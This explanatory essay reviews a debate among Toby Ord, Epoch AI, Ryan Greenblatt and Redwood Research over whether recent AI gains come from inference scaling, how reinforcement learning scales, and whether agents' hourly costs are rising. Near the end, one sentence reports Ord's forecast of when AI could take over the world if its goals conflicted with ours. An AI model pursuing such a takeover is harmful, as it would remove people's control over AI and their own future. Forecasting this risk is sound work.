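Ord's wider case starts with the models that reason at length before answering. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (Ord, 2025), he compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumes Anthropic built it from. He plots the newer model's scores against the number of tokens it used and draws a line through them. If the older model's score lies 6 points below this line, he credits reinforcement learning with a 6-point improvement for the same number of tokens, and longer reasoning with the rest of the improvement.

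| Test | Gain with equal tokens | Further gain from more tokens | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH level 5) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Practice problems for a mathematics contest (OTIS Mock AIME) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The gain on MATH took up to thirty times as many tokens, and someone has to pay for them every time the model answers a question. Two researchers at Epoch AI had attributed only about half of the improvement to longer reasoning, based on a comparison of the older model with the newer one with its separate reasoning switched off. Ord points out that even then the newer model wrote about twice as much as the older one, so part of the gain that seemed to come from better training also came from longer reasoning.

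Ord's percentages depend on the order in which he counts the two causes. He adds the training first and then the extra tokens, but the older model might have gained very little from thirty times as many tokens. If so, the 28 points required both, and crediting the training would be just as reasonable. Ord accepts that reinforcement learning taught the model to use long reasoning productively. His figures are therefore better evidence about who has to pay for the gain than about what caused it.

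It is also hard to tell how good the longer reasoning is. Scores tend to rise nearly linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, but the share of problems a weak model solves at least once rises the same way with the number of attempts. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, Ord guesses that OpenAI's o1 did better than brute force, since otherwise it would probably not have taken so long to develop, but he adds that OpenAI's published data provide little evidence of this.

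### The cost of more reinforcement learning

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning is an extremely inefficient way to improve models without lengthening their reasoning. His main evidence is two charts OpenAI published with o1, showing the model's scores on AIME, a mathematics contest for school pupils. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but Ord reads both as covering a hundredfold increase in compute. Over that range, more test-time compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%.

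The line for reinforcement learning is roughly half as steep as the line for test-time compute. Because the scale is logarithmic, a gain that takes 100 times as much test-time compute would take roughly 100 × 100, or 10,000, times as much reinforcement learning. A later OpenAI chart fits this estimate, since 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

Ord finds the same pattern between generations of reasoning models. Earlier models needed about three times as many tokens to match successors trained with an estimated ten times as much reinforcement learning. But the successors may have improved in other ways, so this comparison probably overstates the benefit of reinforcement learning.

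These gains took little extra compute at first, because developers used so little reinforcement learning. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase raises it from 1% to 10% of the compute used for pretraining, so the total grows by about 9%. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, from 2 units to 11. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached the point of equal compute in July 2025, and in October Ord thought other leading companies were probably not far behind.

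He estimates that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would now take a million times as much reinforcement learning. Each such jump took about 100 times as much pretraining, which he takes to be worth 1,000 times as much test-time compute. Getting the same gain from reinforcement learning takes twice as many factors of ten, which gives a million. The estimate is rough because the conversion from pretraining to test-time compute is uncertain. At the rate Jones measured in Hex, 100 times as much training is worth only about 225 times as much search, which would reduce the million to about 50,000, though no company could afford that either.

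Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions whether even the first step is reliable. The charts have no numbers and few data points, and a better training method can change the slope. In one experiment at a much smaller scale, an improved method had more than twice the slope of an older one. If the same were true for the o1 chart, reinforcement learning would be about as efficient as test-time compute, and the 10,000 would fall to 100. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI had little reason to use its reinforcement learning efficiently when it cost so little, and that methods have probably improved considerably since.

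Epoch AI still agrees that longer reasoning is often the more efficient way to improve results on tasks a model can already solve, and that reinforcement learning helps with new tasks largely because the model learns to use longer outputs well. So the disagreement is about how fast the costs rise and how long they last.

### What an hour of an agent's work costs

Ord calculates agents' hourly cost to find out whether they have become more expensive to run. He divides the cost of running an agent on a task at its 50% time horizon by the length of that horizon in human working time. If an agent has a two-hour horizon and an attempt at a two-hour task costs $240, its hourly cost is $120.

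METR published a chart of how time horizons grew as agents spent more money on each task. The table uses the values Ord read from it and his figure of $120 an hour for a human software engineer.

| Agent | Length of task | Agent's hourly cost | Cost per attempt | Cost of a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | $13 | $9.75 | $90 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 | $240 | $240 |
| o3 | 1.5 hours | $350 | $525 | $180 |

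GPT-5 saved a lot of money on 45-minute tasks but none on two-hour tasks, which cost almost 25 times as much. Between these lengths, doubling the length of a task multiplied its cost by about ten.

Ord marks two points on each agent's curve, the sweet spot and the saturation point. The agent's hourly cost is lowest at the sweet spot, and beyond it the total cost grows faster than the task length. Grok 4 cost 40 cents an hour at its sweet spot, and o3 cost $40. At the saturation point, a 10% increase in cost makes the horizon only 1% longer. If the curve continued at that slope, doubling the horizon would cost about a thousand times as much.

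Agents with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour at both points. Ord concludes that the hourly cost is probably rising exponentially, and that part of METR's trend comes from spending that can't keep growing at this rate. But he had data on only a few models, and METR's prices for the OpenAI models were estimates that may have been several times too high. If the true prices were a third as high, o3 would cost about $117 an hour, slightly less than the engineer. Ord later described his evidence as weak and the trend as noisy.

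He points out that all these agents also failed half the time. But doubling the price to account for this would be misleading, because an agent's repeated runs on the same task often end the same way.

### More money for the same task, or a longer task

In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says he thinks people often confuse two reasons for rising costs. One is that models use more computation relative to the cost of a person doing the same task. The other is that models do longer tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them.

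An invented comparison shows why this matters.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task it completes half the time | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Cost per attempt | $6 | $24 |
| Cost of a person at $120 an hour | $120 | $480 |
| Model's cost as a share of the person's | 5% | 5% |

Someone who looks at spending per task will credit the progress to money, because the new model costs four times as much. By Greenblatt's definition, the model has become better, because it still costs 5% as much as a person. If the new model cost $240 per attempt, it would cost 50% as much as a person, and both definitions would attribute at least part of the progress to more spending.

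However, neither definition accounts for what the old model could do with $24. It might also have completed four-hour tasks, in which case the company only needed a larger budget. The company needed the new model if the old one got stuck after 70 minutes' worth of work at any budget.

Ord's hourly cost would be $6 for both models. So on agents, he and Greenblatt use practically the same measure but disagree about whether it has risen. In Ord's analysis of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, the questions stayed the same while the number of tokens grew up to thirtyfold, which counts as more spending by Greenblatt's definition too. It then matters how often developers can repeat such an increase. If thirty times as many tokens raise the cost from 0.1% to 3% of a person's, another increase of the same size raises it to 90%, and a third makes the model far more expensive than the person.

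Greenblatt expects an agent's cost to rise roughly in line with the length of the task at first. Beyond a certain length, each further gain takes much more computation, but better models reach that point later. He suspected that most progress in 2025 came from better models pushing that point back, although some of the advances behind the gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad probably depended on spending more relative to human cost. His charts use invented data, so they illustrate the argument but don't test it.

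Ord replied that the early part of METR's curves looks even better than Greenblatt assumed, because for some agents the horizon seems to grow with about the fifth power of the cost. Doubling the spending would then allow tasks 32 times as long. But newer OpenAI models were not always cheaper than older ones for the same task, and even when a new model was better at every budget, its sweet spot could have a higher hourly cost.

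Greenblatt answered that METR's curves show what an agent has achieved when someone stops it early, not the best it could do on each budget. An agent with $100 may spend the first $20 reading files and planning, so it will have little to show if someone stops it there. If it had known that it had only $20, it might have started on the solution at once. Ord agreed. The problem weakens his estimates for small budgets in particular, and also his point about the fifth power, because some of the steep early rise may come from agents starting to submit their work.

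Redwood Research's 2026 analysis tests the disputed claim more directly and finds that the ratio of AI cost to human cost at the 50% time horizon has not risen. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of human cost, horizons double about every three months. At the human wage Ord uses, that cap is $3.75 an hour, or $7.50 for a two-hour task, compared with the $240 that GPT-5 had cost on such a task.

This is much stronger evidence than Ord's readings from a single chart. If rising spending relative to human cost had driven most of the trend, the cap should have slowed it considerably, but three months is almost the same as the 89 days in METR's table. However, the same cap can allow more computation as prices fall. If the price per token drops by a factor of ten, a model can use ten times as many tokens. The finding therefore makes cost look like a weaker limit on progress, but it doesn't show that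 models now need less trial and error.

### How quickly prices fall

Epoch AI's main reply to Ord is that a high price may not last. He looked only at models that were among the best when they came out, so he didn't measure how much cheaper the same ability became later.

Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given ability falls five- to tenfold a year. It gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token was more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold over those eight months, which is a rate of about fivefold a year.

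Several improvements contribute to this. Developers can train a small model on the reasoning of a large one, make models reason more concisely, and run them more efficiently. Newer chips do more calculations per dollar. In the FrontierMath example, GPT-5.2 needed less than an eighth as many tokens. That is evidence of a better model and not just cheaper computation, although larger models can use more computation per token.

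Gundlach and colleagues (2025) likewise found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell while the cost of runs with the newest models rose. Both can happen at once because a company that waits a year pays much less for the same work, while one that always buys the best model may pay more every year.

Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too optimistic. Small models that learn from larger ones tend to do especially well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. Models below a certain size may also be unable to be good general agents, however well developers train them.

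Ord partly anticipated this reply in his essay on agents, where he wrote that people might have to wait for prices to come down after a model first reaches a given time horizon. Falling prices are compatible with his view as long as the cost at launch rises too. Suppose a new ability costs ten times as much as customers will pay. They have to wait one year if prices fall tenfold a year, or about 17 months if prices fall fivefold a year. If the next ability launches at a hundred times what they will pay, the wait doubles.

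Customers may also be willing to pay more per hour for longer tasks. Comparing costs per hour assumes that a two-hour task is worth twice as much as a one-hour task, but a finished program may be worth far more than several unfinished parts. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), a reader raised this point, citing OpenAI charts that show the company's computing power and revenue both roughly tripling each year. Ord believes the numbers but doubts that more computing power caused revenue to grow at the same rate. He thinks it more likely that the growing revenue determined how much computing power OpenAI could afford.

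### What follows for forecasts

Suppose an agent completes half of the 16-hour tasks it attempts, for a tenth of what a person costs. If the length of task that agents can complete at this rate doubles every four months, a successor will manage 128-hour tasks, or about three weeks of work, a year later. A person paid $120 an hour would cost $15,360 for a task of that length.

If Redwood Research is right and the ratio stays the same, an attempt by the new agent will cost about $1,540. Companies could use it almost as soon as it appears, and a forecast based on METR's trend would be a reasonable guide to what they can afford. If the ratio rises tenfold in that year, the agent will cost as much as the person. METR would report the same horizon in both cases. But in the second, companies would have to wait another year, with prices falling tenfold, before the agent again cost a tenth as much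 as the person.

Ord's view implies a growing delay between when AI can do a task and when people can afford to use it for that task. He expected METR's time horizons to keep rising in 2026, partly because METR's measurements are not sensitive to cost. He also thought developers could increase the computing power used for reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched that used for pretraining, and perhaps tenfold again after that. So he predicted only a little slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thinks greater computing power has driven much of AI's progress since 2020 and will contribute about half as much in future, though he doesn't rule out the discovery of a new way to use computing power.

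Redwood Research's result answers his argument about hourly costs but not the one about training. Even if each new model is cheap to run, new models may improve more slowly once reinforcement learning takes up most of the training budget. Epoch AI disputes this only by showing that the evidence for it is thin, so the question about training is less certain than the one about running costs.

Ord adds that developers mostly apply reinforcement learning to work that a program can check. He thinks benchmark scores are therefore a worse guide to a model's other abilities than they used to be, and that progress on harder-to-check work may already be slower than METR's trend suggests. Slower progress on such work would matter to a hospital or a law firm even if agents cost nothing to run.

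Despite this, Ord does not confidently predict that advanced AI is far away. In *Broad Timelines*, he estimates when AI will be able to double the rate of scientific and technological progress and, if its goals conflicted with ours, to take over the world. His median is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. A change in the cost of agents might move the median by a few years, which is small compared with that range, but it could decide what a company automates next year.

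### Measurements that would decide between them

METR or another evaluator could give old and new models the same tasks with several fixed budgets, such as $5, $50 and $500, and tell each agent its budget in advance. Telling them would answer Greenblatt's objection to the existing curves. If old models with large budgets did nearly as well as new ones, Ord would be right about the importance of spending. If new models did much better even on $5, most of the progress would have come from better models or cheaper computation. Counting tokens and computation as well as dollars would distinguish between these two causes.

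Ord would also like hourly cost plotted against release date for many more models, with reliable prices. More recently, Ord asked whether an AI benefits as much from ten times as many tokens as a person does from ten times as much time. If it doesn't, agents will become less competitive with people as tasks get longer, until a better model is released.

Settling the dispute over reinforcement learning requires data that only AI companies have. They would have to train copies of the same model with different amounts of reinforcement learning, test each copy at several budgets per task, and publish the charts with numbers on the axes. Tests of released models alone aren't enough, because developers change many other things between models.

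The most useful figure for customers would be the price of a completed task, including failed attempts and checks. If people do the checking, a cheaper agent may save customers less money than one that succeeds more often.
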